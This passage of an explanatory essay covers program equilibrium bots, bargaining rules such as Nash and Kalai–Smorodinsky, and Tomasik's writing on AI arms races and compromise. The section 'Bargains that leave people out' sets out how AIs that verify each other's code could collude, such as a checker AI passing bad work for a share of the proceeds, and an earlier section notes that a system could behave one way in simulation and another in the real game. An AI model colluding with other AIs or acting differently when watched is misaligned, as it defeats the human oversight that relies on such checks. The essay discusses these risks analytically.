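Even specialists make mistakes with these programs. Critch and colleagues described one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and gave as an easy example that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that for large *k* it defects against every opponent. Because "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, a proof that the program defects also proves the statement it is looking for, which makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that it defects therefore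 exists.

To avoid errors like this, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. They believe it is the first computer-checked version for programs with limited searches. Language-model agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Lean checks every step, so readers do not need to trust the agents, but they do need to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

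More than half of the code replaces one of Critch's assumptions with a proof. Critch had assumed that the length needed to prove that a proof exists is proportional to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16 in the original's length. Their bound is much weaker, but it is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

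They examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs and settled 69. The other nine depend on an open question in logic. When a search for a proof of at most *k* characters fails, proving that it failed may take more than *k* characters. A second program with the same limit might therefore be unable to confirm that the first program took its default action.

This matters for PrudentBot, whose DefectBot test requires a proof that another program's proof search fails. The version without limits uses the stronger system PA+1 for this proof. Duclaux and colleagues wrote a version that uses one system and one limit for both searches. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the open question. FairBot, by contrast, still cooperates when its computation is limited.

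Speed is another problem, because a program that checks every string of characters in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues pointed out that the order does not matter, so two DupocBots that tried the right proof first would cooperate in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on how each program is written, so programs by different people would need a more flexible search. Critch and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary computer could run two DupocBots until they cooperate, and listed this as an open problem.

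### Programs that run their opponent

Oesterheld's simulation-based program, the grounded FairBot, avoids the endless loop by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two grounded FairBots meet, each program that runs has probability ε of ending the chain. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, and its average length is 1/ε programs. With ε = 0.1, the average is ten, and the chance of more than fifty is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both players are certain to cooperate.

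To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose an opponent cooperates with the grounded FairBot with probability *x*. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. In this Prisoner's Dilemma a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. The opponent's expected utility is therefore

1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)*x*) − *x* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*x*.

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's payoff increases with *x*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 2. If ε is above 1/2, the opponent does better by defecting. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium if ε is above 0 and at most 1/2. Oesterheld gives the upper limit as 2/3 because he uses slightly different payoffs.

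Unlike DupocBot, the grounded FairBot is exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so with ε = 0.1 it gets 0.9 on average, while DupocBot gets 1. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. With ε = 0.01 the loss is 0.01, but two grounded FairBots playing each other run a hundred programs on average.

Oesterheld again uses Löb's theorem to prove that the grounded FairBot cooperates with a DupocBot that has no limit on its search. If PA proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, either immediately or by copying. PA can prove both steps, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates.

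The grounded FairBot fails PrudentBot's original test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. It passes if PrudentBot instead requires only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with some minimum probability no higher than 1 − ε. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* (2025), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, later studied which equilibria simulation can support.

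### Partial transparency

All these programs have the opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only probabilities for which program they are facing. Each program cooperates if the probability that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with is at least a set threshold, such as 0.8, called its caution.

The experiments used eight short programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The payoffs were 3 for defecting alone, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, as in the game used so far, but raises the other player's by 3 instead of 2, so this game favours cooperation slightly more.

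With full transparency, the game had equilibria in which both players always cooperate and others in which both always defect. To see which were more likely to arise, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures and ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, often alongside CooperateBot and a program that makes whatever move its opponent makes against CooperateBot. Adding two programs designed to defect against one particular opponent reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%.

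Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They define transparency as the average share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. With eight equally likely programs there are 3 bits of uncertainty, so at a transparency of 0.48 the information removes about 1.4 bits on average. In one version of the experiment, a program was more likely to mistake one opponent for another if the two behaved alike, and in the other version if they had similar code. The table lists the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

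| Caution | Confusion by behaviour | Confusion by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and confusion by behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

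The exact numbers depend on the choice of programs, and the single threshold depends on the open question of whether proofs that a search failed fit within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that they do not. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but at higher levels of caution, cooperation also appeared at some low levels of transparency and was absent at the levels between low and high.

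They also prove a more general theorem. If each player can always switch to a program that makes any chosen move and looks the same to the opponent, and players do not randomise over programs, then the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. Information about a program therefore supports cooperation only if it would reveal a switch to defection. For example, testing the opponent's program only on a fixed list of cases is not enough, because the opponent can submit a program that cooperates on the list and defects in the real game.

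### Learning instead of programming

Training shapes the behaviour of modern AI systems by gradually adjusting large sets of numbers. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) models this with two players who each adjust a single number, θ₁ or θ₂. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in the direction that increases its own payoff.

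Suppose both numbers start near zero and player 1 raises θ₁ slightly. If this raises player 1's probability of cooperating by a small amount *d*, it raises player 2's by γ*d*. Player 1 loses *d* by cooperating more and gains 2γ*d* from player 2's response, so the change benefits player 1 if γ is above 1/2. The general formula from Todorov and colleagues gives the same threshold for these payoffs. The calculation matches the one for the grounded FairBot, which responds to its opponent with strength 1 − ε, so cooperating with it is worthwhile if 2(1 − ε) is above 1.

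This threshold determines only the direction in which learning starts, so Todorov and colleagues test separately whether the end point is an equilibrium. They also tried small neural networks that learned how to respond to the other player. Networks that started with a response of 1.5 times their sensitivity to their own number kept a conditional response and reached high payoffs in several games. Networks that started with no response often failed to learn one and did not reliably reach cooperation.

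In the basic model, γ is part of the rules, so a player cannot choose to ignore the other's number, whereas DupocBot's programmer chooses to make the bot's move depend on its opponent. The model therefore shows what selfish learning leads to once two systems respond to each other, but not why they would start responding.

### What separates these models from deployed AI systems

Duclaux and colleagues expect their transparency effect to appear in leading language models, but their experiments use eight short programs. They describe closing the gap between such programs and large neural networks as a major task for future work. Todorov and colleagues assume that each player can see all of the other's numbers, and they study only symmetric two-player games played once.

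Access to a neural network's weights would not be enough for DupocBot. It defects against a cooperative opponent if the opponent's code is too complex for it to prove, within its proof-length limit, that the opponent will cooperate, and a network with billions of weights is probably an extreme case. Simulation avoids this problem, but it requires a complete copy of the other system and the inputs that system would receive in the real interaction. A system that could tell when it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

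Critch and colleagues argue that their results extend beyond programs that write formal proofs. For the results to apply, an agent must be able to express facts about numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they require. The researchers regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, which gives some reason to expect the results to apply to very capable systems. But an agent that can reason this way won't necessarily act on its conclusion. DupocBot cooperates after finding a proof because it is programmed to. An AI system could prove that its opponent will cooperate and still defect, unless its developers tied its action to the proof in a way the opponent could verify.

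They also argue that the usual theory makes a similar demand, because players in a one-off game have no obvious way to reach a Nash equilibrium unless they already understand each other fairly well. Players with that understanding could use it to reveal binding commitments instead. This is a fair reply to game theorists who find shared source code too unrealistic to study, but it is less useful for predicting what AI systems will do, because a forecast of a player's move can be accurate without showing how that move would change if the other player's program changed.

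## How maximisers might divide the gains from cooperation

Programs that read each other's code can enforce an agreement, but they must first choose one. Suppose two programs play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could both cooperate throughout and get 8 each. Or one could defect once while the other cooperates throughout, which gives the defector 9 and the cooperator 6. Both deals beat constant defection, which gives 4 each, and Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows either in equilibrium. But the players rank the two deals differently, so they have a bargaining problem.

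Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each player follows an equilibrium slightly better for itself, the combined result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

A bargaining problem consists of the pairs of utilities that two parties can reach by agreement and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The parties can also agree to a lottery over deals. Economists have proposed several rules for picking one deal.

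### The Nash solution

John Nash's rule, from 1950, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' utilities from the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities if they fail to agree.

Suppose Nora and Sam can share 10 units of a resource, and both have a utility of zero if they fail to agree. Nora's utility is the number of units she gets, *x*. Sam's is √(10 − *x*), the square root of the number he gets, so each extra unit matters less to him than the one before. Nash's rule maximises *x*√(10 − *x*), which is the same as maximising its square, *x*²(10 − *x*). The derivative, 20*x* − 3*x*², is zero at *x* = 20/3. Nora gets about 6.67 units and Sam gets about 3.33.

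Nash derived the rule from axioms that a fair-minded arbitrator might accept. The Institute for New Economic Thinking lists them, among others, in *Thirteen ways to split a cake*:

- Independence of scale: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility function does not change the deal.
- Efficiency: the deal leaves no room for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.
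- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get equal utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they choose.

Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies all four conditions. It also works when utilities have no common scale. A reply in the discussion of *No independence of irrelevant alternatives* explains that the disagreement point provides a zero for each party. The choice of units doesn't affect the result, because if Sam's utilities were ten times larger, every product would be ten times larger too, and the same deal would still have the largest product.

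Sam gets less because his utility flattens as his share grows, so he gains less by holding out for more. This gives him a reason to lie. If he convinced Nora that his utility was simply the number of units he gets, the rule would maximise *x*(10 − *x*) and give them 5 each. Reading each other's code might prevent this lie, but only if the code shows what each party really wants.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

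In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that compares what each party gets with the best it could have hoped for. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the highest utility each party could get from any deal the other would still accept over no deal. The rule picks the best deal at which both parties get the same fraction of their possible gain:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂)

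Nora's best possible utility is 10 and Sam's is √10, or about 3.16. If *s* is Nora's fraction *x*/10, the condition becomes *s* = √(1 − *s*), so *s*² + *s* − 1 = 0 and *s* is about 0.618. Nora gets about 6.18 units and Sam gets about 3.82.

| Rule | Nora's units | Sam's units | Nora's utility as a share of her best | Sam's utility as a share of his best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.67 | 3.33 | 67% | 58% |
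| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.18 | 3.82 | 62% | 62% |

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other axioms but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that a party does not lose when the set of possible deals grows so that it can get more at each level of the other party's utility, while the other's best possible result stays the same. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no rule that meets the other axioms can satisfy both monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

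Each rule gives an odd result when it breaks the other's axiom. Suppose Nora has room to store only 7 units. Nash's rule still gives her 6.67, because that deal is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now measures her share against a best result of 7, so it cuts her from 6.18 units to 4.97, even though the storage limit only rules out deals that neither rule would have chosen.

Nash's rule can leave one party worse off when the available options improve. Suppose two firms can reach utilities of (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), or any lottery over these. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both pick (75, 75). Then a new technology makes (100, 70) possible. Nash's rule switches to it, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and the second firm's utility falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead gives both firms about 76.9, using a lottery between (0, 100) and (100,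 70).

Two reasonable rules can give different splits, and each party has a motive to prefer the one that gives it more. Nalebuff (2019) describes his own negotiation with a partner 2,000 times the size of his side. The partner could buy ingredients so cheaply that a deal would save 5 million dollars, which the two sides had to split. One can judge a split by what each side gains or by what each gives up relative to its ideal outcome. Nalebuff writes that when these lead to different results, each side picks the view that favours it. Being a better utility maximiser would not remove the motive to do this.

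### Adding two utility functions together

LessWrong's *Fairness* lists two posts from July 2009: an introduction to cooperative game theory by Wei Dai, a regular contributor, and an attempt by Slepnev to define fairness geometrically. Slepnev's rule was based only on the efficient deals. He gave it up after Dai pointed out that such a rule could give a player less than they would get by refusing the deal.

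Dai had already suggested that AIs might find it more efficient to merge than to trade. Two AIs could build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities and hand over their resources to it. But they would still have to bargain over the weights. If Nora's and Sam's successor maximised the plain sum *x* + √(10 − *x*), it would give Nora 9.75 units. Multiplying Sam's utilities by ten doesn't change what he wants, but the successor would then give him all 10 units. A weight of about 3.65 on Sam's original utility reproduces Nash's split, and about 3.91 reproduces the Kalai–Smorodinsky split.

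The successor might also have to be something other than a utility maximiser, as Dai (2008) noticed in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Suppose two AIs want the same indivisible object. They might both accept a fair coin toss, but a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives the object to whichever AI has the greater weight. It never strictly prefers the toss, because the toss's expected utility is an average of the two outcomes' utilities and so cannot exceed the higher one. The AI with the lower weight would therefore refuse to merge, even though both would accept a successor committed to tossing the coin. They could avoid the problem in this example by tossing the coin before they merge. Still, Dai's point counts against the view that advanced AIs will remain expected-utility maximisers because they are rational, since two rational AIs might have reason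 to create a successor that isn't one.

Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, discussed the alternatives in *Gains from trade*. He noted that the disagreement point, which he called a default point, is sometimes easy to identify. For example, traders who fail to agree keep the goods they brought, and builders who fail to agree each build for themselves. He objected to both standard solutions, arguing that the product of utilities used in the Nash solution has no intrinsic meaning and that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule generally lowers expected results for the sake of fairness.

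The discussion of *Gains from trade* shows that the alternatives also have problems. When both utilities are linear in resources, maximising a sum generally gives everything to one side. In one example from the discussion, a character called Alice turns down an offer that could have left both her and her trading partner better off. The discussion also includes a suggestion to fix the default point before the offer arrives. This makes sense, but rival AIs might not agree on which moment counts as "before".

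### Bargaining with someone who has a different idea of fairness

If no rule is uniquely right, agents need a way to deal with others who honestly use a different rule. Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a method in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which came out of a MIRI workshop. He assumed that each agent had some "magical" definition of a fair outcome, which he left unspecified, and asked what the agent should do when the other side disagreed.

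In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose you think 8 each is fair, but the other program will agree only to 6 for you and 9 for itself. Accepting would get you 2 more than if you both always defected. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that you should refuse, because otherwise every program that reads your code will offer you only this deal. He also noted that an agent following this principle does not give in to blackmail.

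Refusing an unfair deal outright wastes a lot if the other side sincerely thinks it is fair, so he looked for a compromise. You can accept less than your fair share, as long as the other side also gets less than it would from the deal you consider fair. For example, if that deal would give the other program 8 points, you might accept 7 for yourself and 7.5 for it, which the two of you can arrange by defecting together some of the time. The other program then loses half a point by insisting on its own idea of fairness.

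In his fuller version, each agent lists the deals it would accept in descending order, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with its own utility first. Each step down the list is less fair to the agent and worse for the other side. If the two agents' ideas of fairness are not too far apart, they should find a deal in the middle. Otherwise, they fall back on the Nash equilibrium. An agent must not adjust its list to suit its opponent, because that would reward opponents for exaggerating.

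A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes a simpler version, in which the agent rejects unfair offers at random. It does so often enough that the other side expects to get less the more unfair its offer is. Suppose the agent thinks 5 of 10 units is fair and the other side demands 6. If the agent accepts with probability *p*, the other side expects 6*p* units, which is less than 5 if *p* is below 5/6. So the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6, say 0.83. If the other side demanded 8, the agent would accept with a probability just under 5/8.

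This removes the incentive to exaggerate demands. If you accept with probability 0.83, the side demanding 6 expects 4.98, slightly less than it would get by asking for 5. But if it demands 6 anyway, you expect 0.83 × 4 = 3.32 instead of the 4 you would get by always accepting, and 17% of the time both sides get nothing. In those cases you have to reject an offer that is better for you than no deal. A person might give in at that moment, but if the other side has read a program's code, it can rely on the program to refuse.

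The chance of failure is small when the disagreement is small. Suppose Nora thinks Nash's rule is fair and Sam prefers another textbook rule, Kalai–Smorodinsky, so he asks for 3.82 units where she would give him 3.33. His utilities for these amounts are 1.95 and 1.83, so she accepts with probability just under 0.934, which leaves about a 7% chance of failure.

The right probability depends on what the other side wants and what else it can do. If it could get 2 units elsewhere after a rejection, you would need 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) to be below 5, so *p* would have to be below 3/4. Yudkowsky gave the example of a paperclip buyer who can go next door and get the same unfair deal. Selling that buyer half as many paperclips is no penalty if the neighbour sells the other half. The rule therefore works best when there is only one possible partner, or when all possible partners follow it.

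Armstrong suggested a different rule in the comments, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. In the same example, the side that demanded 6 gets the 5 you think it deserves, you get the 4 it thinks you deserve, and one unit is wasted. Both sides do better than under random rejection, which gives them about 4.98 and 3.32. Neither can increase its share by changing its claim, because the other side's opinion determines that share.

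The weakness is that an agent loses nothing by exaggerating. The other side gets 5 whether it demands 5 or 9, but its demand determines whether you get 5 or 1. One commenter described "pirates", agents that choose whatever hurts others most when their own payoff is the same, and pointed out that even a tiny penalty would deter them. Yudkowsky worried that if agents lose nothing by claiming more against most of a population and gain against a gullible few, everyone will claim more. Two agents that each claim 9 then get 1 each and waste 8.

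As other commenters noticed, Armstrong's rule is Yudkowsky's with the penalty set to zero. Agents who trust each other's reasoning can make the penalty very small, and larger ones are useful when there is noise or suspicion. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalised Yudkowsky's idea to games with any number of players by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. The 2013 discussion had left open whether some players should be allowed to do better than fair at the expense of others.

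### Threats and the disagreement point

All of this depends on the disagreement point, and a party can improve its position by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose Nora and Sam can make 10 dollars together and now care only about money, which they can pass between them. If failed talks leave them both with nothing, they split the 10 dollars equally. But if Sam could respond to failed talks by sabotaging Nora's equipment, at a cost of 1 dollar to him and 5 to her, the disagreement point becomes −5 for Nora and −1 for Sam. Agreeing is now worth 16 dollars more than disagreeing. If each gets half of that gain, Nora ends up with 3 dollars and Sam with 7, which is 2 more than he would get without the threat, even though he never carries it out.

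Economists call this bargaining with variable threats. *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* (2016) reports that when two players know the whole game and can transfer utility like this, all the major variable-threat solutions give the same result. This is mathematically reassuring, but they all reward Sam for being able to do damage.

Alex Appel, who posts on LessWrong as Diffractor, looked for rules that would reward threats less. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, he started from one of the threat-based solutions, the CoCo value. As he described it, both players choose a fallback strategy in case they cannot agree, then bargain from the outcome those strategies would produce. The split depends on which fallbacks are allowed. If Sam had to choose the fallback that was best for him, he would leave Nora's equipment alone, and they would again get 5 each. Appel asked readers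 to treat the problem as still open. In September 2022 he introduced the ROSE value, another proposal for a threat-resistant way to divide gains.

A better formula helps only if both parties use it. If Sam insists on 7 and Nora thinks 5 is fair, she again has to reject at random, and rejection now means sabotage. To keep Sam's expected result below 5, she has to accept with a probability below 3/4. If he makes the demand anyway, she expects only about 1 dollar, because she loses 5 about a quarter of the time. Resisting threats can therefore lead to large losses when deterrence fails. Capable agents might still reach that point, for example by racing to commit first.

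### Bargains that leave people out

Yudkowsky has used this theory to argue that AIs able to reason about each other's code may strike deals that leave humans out. AIs could check each other's conditional promises by analysing the code behind them. People could not analyse a far more capable system's code well enough to rely on its promises, and they have no source code to show in return. If a developer set one AI to check another's work, the checker might therefore let bad work through in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

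This argument about a multipolar world, from a co-founder of MIRI, gives another reason to work on one AI at a time. If AIs that don't care about people can cooperate against them, building more of these AIs does little to protect people.

The game theory gives no reason to expect that AIs built to cooperate will be kind to everyone. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. People would be in much the same position as CooperateBot if they could not make their cooperation depend on an AI's in a way the AI can verify.

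People who cannot read the AIs' code could still get a share of the gains. Suppose two AIs can produce 12 units using power stations that people control, and 8 without them. People's cooperation is then worth 4 units, and if the AIs bargain as a bloc and split that gain equally with people, people get 2. They get nothing if the AIs can replace the power stations or easily seize them. The argument that people would get nothing therefore depends on the AIs being powerful enough to do without people's cooperation, as well as being able to verify each other's promises.

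AIs also might not be able to verify each other's promises, since large neural networks are so hard to analyse. People have long made deals without knowing each other's thoughts, by using inspections, deposits and exchanges in small steps. Some of these methods could work with AIs too, at least while people can still penalise cheating.

The AIs would also have to agree on how to divide what they gain, and there is no generally accepted rule for doing so. I would not rely much on this difficulty as a protection against their cooperating, because two AIs that disagreed modestly about fairness could lose a few per cent of the gains and still prefer a deal to a fight.

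A better protection is for at least one of the AIs to want what people want. Bargaining rules apply to whatever utility functions the parties have, so an AI that values human welfare would bargain for it without people having to take part. How much people got would depend on that AI's bargaining position, including how well it could resist threats against them.

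## Early suffering-risk writing on arms races, compromise and worst cases

Bargaining rules divide the gains from a deal, but the parties might prefer to race to win everything. Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of the Foundational Research Institute, published several essays on this problem in 2013. He thought the amount of suffering in the far future depended a lot on whether the nations and groups competing to build advanced AI would compromise.

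### A race with many entrants and one winner

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), which he revised until February 2016, Tomasik expected governments to build general AI first, or at least to control whoever did. He thought such a system would threaten national security, so the US military would at some point take the project away from a company like Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. He took the Manhattan Project and the Space Race as signs that the US government can make technical breakthroughs when it tries hard. He allowed for exceptions, such as progress too sudden for anyone to react to, or developers who hide or move to a country that protects them. Private companies still lead AI development, so his prediction has not yet come true.

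Tomasik worried that countries in a race would skimp on safety to improve their chances of winning. He also expected hostility to affect what the winner did with its AI. Yudkowsky had proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, but Tomasik doubted that either side in a cold war would agree to include the other side's values.

A made-up example shows why racing is hard to avoid. Two countries each choose to build AI carefully or hastily. A careful project has a 90% chance of producing an AI its builders can control, and a hasty one has a 60% chance. If both choose the same approach, each wins the race half the time, but a hasty country beats a careful one 90% of the time. Each country values its own controlled AI at 100 and everything else at 0. The table lists country A's expected utility first.

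| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 45, 45 | 9, 54 |
| A is hasty | 54, 9 | 30, 30 |

Each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Tomasik compared the race for general AI to this game.

One of Tomasik's remedies was to reduce nationalism, since there would be no point in racing if neither side cared who won. Suppose each country values the other's controlled AI at *v* instead of 0. Against a careful rival, care is worth 45 + 0.45*v* and haste 54 + 0.09*v*, so care is better if *v* is above 25. Against a hasty rival, care is better only if *v* is above 87.5. Between these values, each country wants to be careful only if it expects the other to be careful too. Inspections could provide that assurance, and he also recommended better verification, stronger treaties and stronger international institutions.

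The history of arms control is discouraging. Tomasik quoted Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to pursue at the time. He also quoted John McGinnis, who thought that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI weapons. Tomasik drew some encouragement from the bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but suggested that the best hope might be a single world government. Establishing one would take a very long time, and an AI arms race could start much sooner.

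A friend warned Tomasik that publicising the idea of an AI arms race might cause governments to start one earlier. He took this seriously but thought the risk was small, because powerful AI was already familiar from films and governments that considered the problem decades in advance would have more time to negotiate. He was also unsure that a race between governments would be worse than one among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate.

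Tomasik still suspected that "more direct MIRI-type research" had higher expected value than promoting international cooperation, which he recommended mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI. He also assumed that whoever built the first AI could take over the world. The essay therefore describes many governments competing before the first AI and only one power afterwards. It does not consider how several AIs would deal with each other.

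### Splitting the future instead of fighting for it

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik imagined two movements racing to control the first general AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so racing has an expected utility of 50 for each.

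In Tomasik's hypothetical compromise, the two sides agree to eliminate 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals do not depend on. They also keep some copies of everything for diversity. Tomasik supposed that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as total victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of a gamble with an expected value of 50.

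Both gain because each can satisfy its most important wishes first. Both can also gain from splitting a single resource if each extra unit matters less than the one before. Suppose two AIs compete for 100 units, and each values its share at the square root of the number of units. Winning everything is worth 10, so an even chance of it is worth 5, while half the units for certain are worth about 7.1.

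The gain from compromise can disappear with other utility functions. If one AI wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and both value resources in proportion to their amount, a two-thirds chance of everything is worth as much to them as a guaranteed two-thirds. They would need another reason to settle, such as that fighting would destroy resources or that some materials suit one of them better. An agent whose utility grows with the square of its resources would rather gamble than split them, because half of everything is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. Tomasik thought such agents were rare.

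The disagreement point here is what each side expects from fighting, so the stronger side gets more. In another of Tomasik's examples, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists, and Nash's bargaining rule gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik disliked that power determines the shares but saw no way around it.

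The economist Robin Hanson had earlier claimed that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. A post at Econlib (2009) objected that some parties may have a comparative advantage in conflict, and that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight. Weighting the deal by power partly answers this objection, because a party that is good at fighting gets a larger share. But it does not help if that party overestimates its chances of winning, or if neither side can trust the other to keep its word.

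Tomasik noted that compromise requires enforcement, which would be much harder if one faction won and had no opposition left. He suggested that the factions could agree on a division before anyone colonised space, or send out a jointly agreed "compromise payload". Even then, he doubted that AIs could keep their goals unchanged for billions of years.

People also compromise less than Tomasik's argument would predict. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that charities for and against gun control could each give some of their money to a cause that both support, but Tomasik knew of no organisation that arranged this. The group's 2020 research agenda later examined why capable agents might fail to reach a deal.

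Tomasik's essay is harder to reconcile with the charge that utility maximisation led researchers to neglect other agents, because its argument for compromise is an expected-utility calculation about competing agents. He also considered a future shared by many agents with different values, although his main examples were races with a single winner.

### Catastrophes that make compromise harder

Tomasik applied the same reasoning to pandemics, nuclear war and financial collapse in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). Most such disasters would leave survivors. In a 2008 survey he cited, the median estimate was a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill more than a billion people, but only a 1% chance that they would cause extinction. He was more concerned about what the survivors would do, because disasters make war more likely, and war encourages countries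 to develop technology quickly and accept more risk. The nuclear programmes he listed, from the Manhattan Project to those of India and Pakistan, all came out of international conflicts.

Tomasik guessed that a future shaped by an AI race might be worse than a cautious one by "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%". That range is too wide to help much in deciding how much effort to spend on preventing a race. He preferred to work directly on compromise, because the path from preventing a pandemic to a better AI agreement is long and uncertain.

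In July 2015 Tomasik added a note that partly reversed his view of catastrophes. Some of them, such as those involving engineered diseases, now seemed more likely than he had thought to cause extinction rather than only disorder and conflict. For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, extinction has the advantage of preventing whatever suffering a spacefaring civilisation would cause. He therefore stopped supporting efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI. He made an exception for AI because most general AIs would colonise space even if humans died out. He still held in the essay that nobody should ever support catastrophes, since so many people care deeply about preventing them.

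Someone who also values future happiness has no reason to accept this reversal. It depends more on his ethical premise, which most people do not share, than on his estimates of what would happen.

### Ranking futures by their suffering

GiveWell (2015) described a very different ranking, which it associated with MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, among others. On this view, humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing smaller catastrophes. Tomasik had already argued in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011) that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering. He recommended working to make such a future good if it happens, rather than working to ensure it happens.

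David Althaus and Lukas Gloor developed this argument in 2016. They compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets whose prizes are possible futures. A few tickets lead to utopia, but others lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether more tickets are worth having depends on how much happiness a person thinks it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. People who give more weight to suffering should try to remove the worst tickets.

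Even a mostly happy future can involve an s-risk. In one of their examples, an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, and many people would still consider that future very good. But the unhappy beings would vastly outnumber everyone alive today.

Althaus and Gloor argued that s-risks are more likely than they seem because there are many ways for one to occur. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. But nobody has measured the 3%. If each chance were 0.3%, the combined chance would be only about 3%. The ways also might not be independent.

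People who judge futures by how much suffering they contain and people who judge them by whether humanity goes extinct can disagree about the same policy. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) considers the two kinds of risk together, partly because measures against one may increase the other. Althaus and Gloor advised people who prioritise s-risks to compromise with those who want humanity to have a long future in space. Their advice applied Tomasik's argument for compromise to disagreements among altruists.

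### Fail-safe measures

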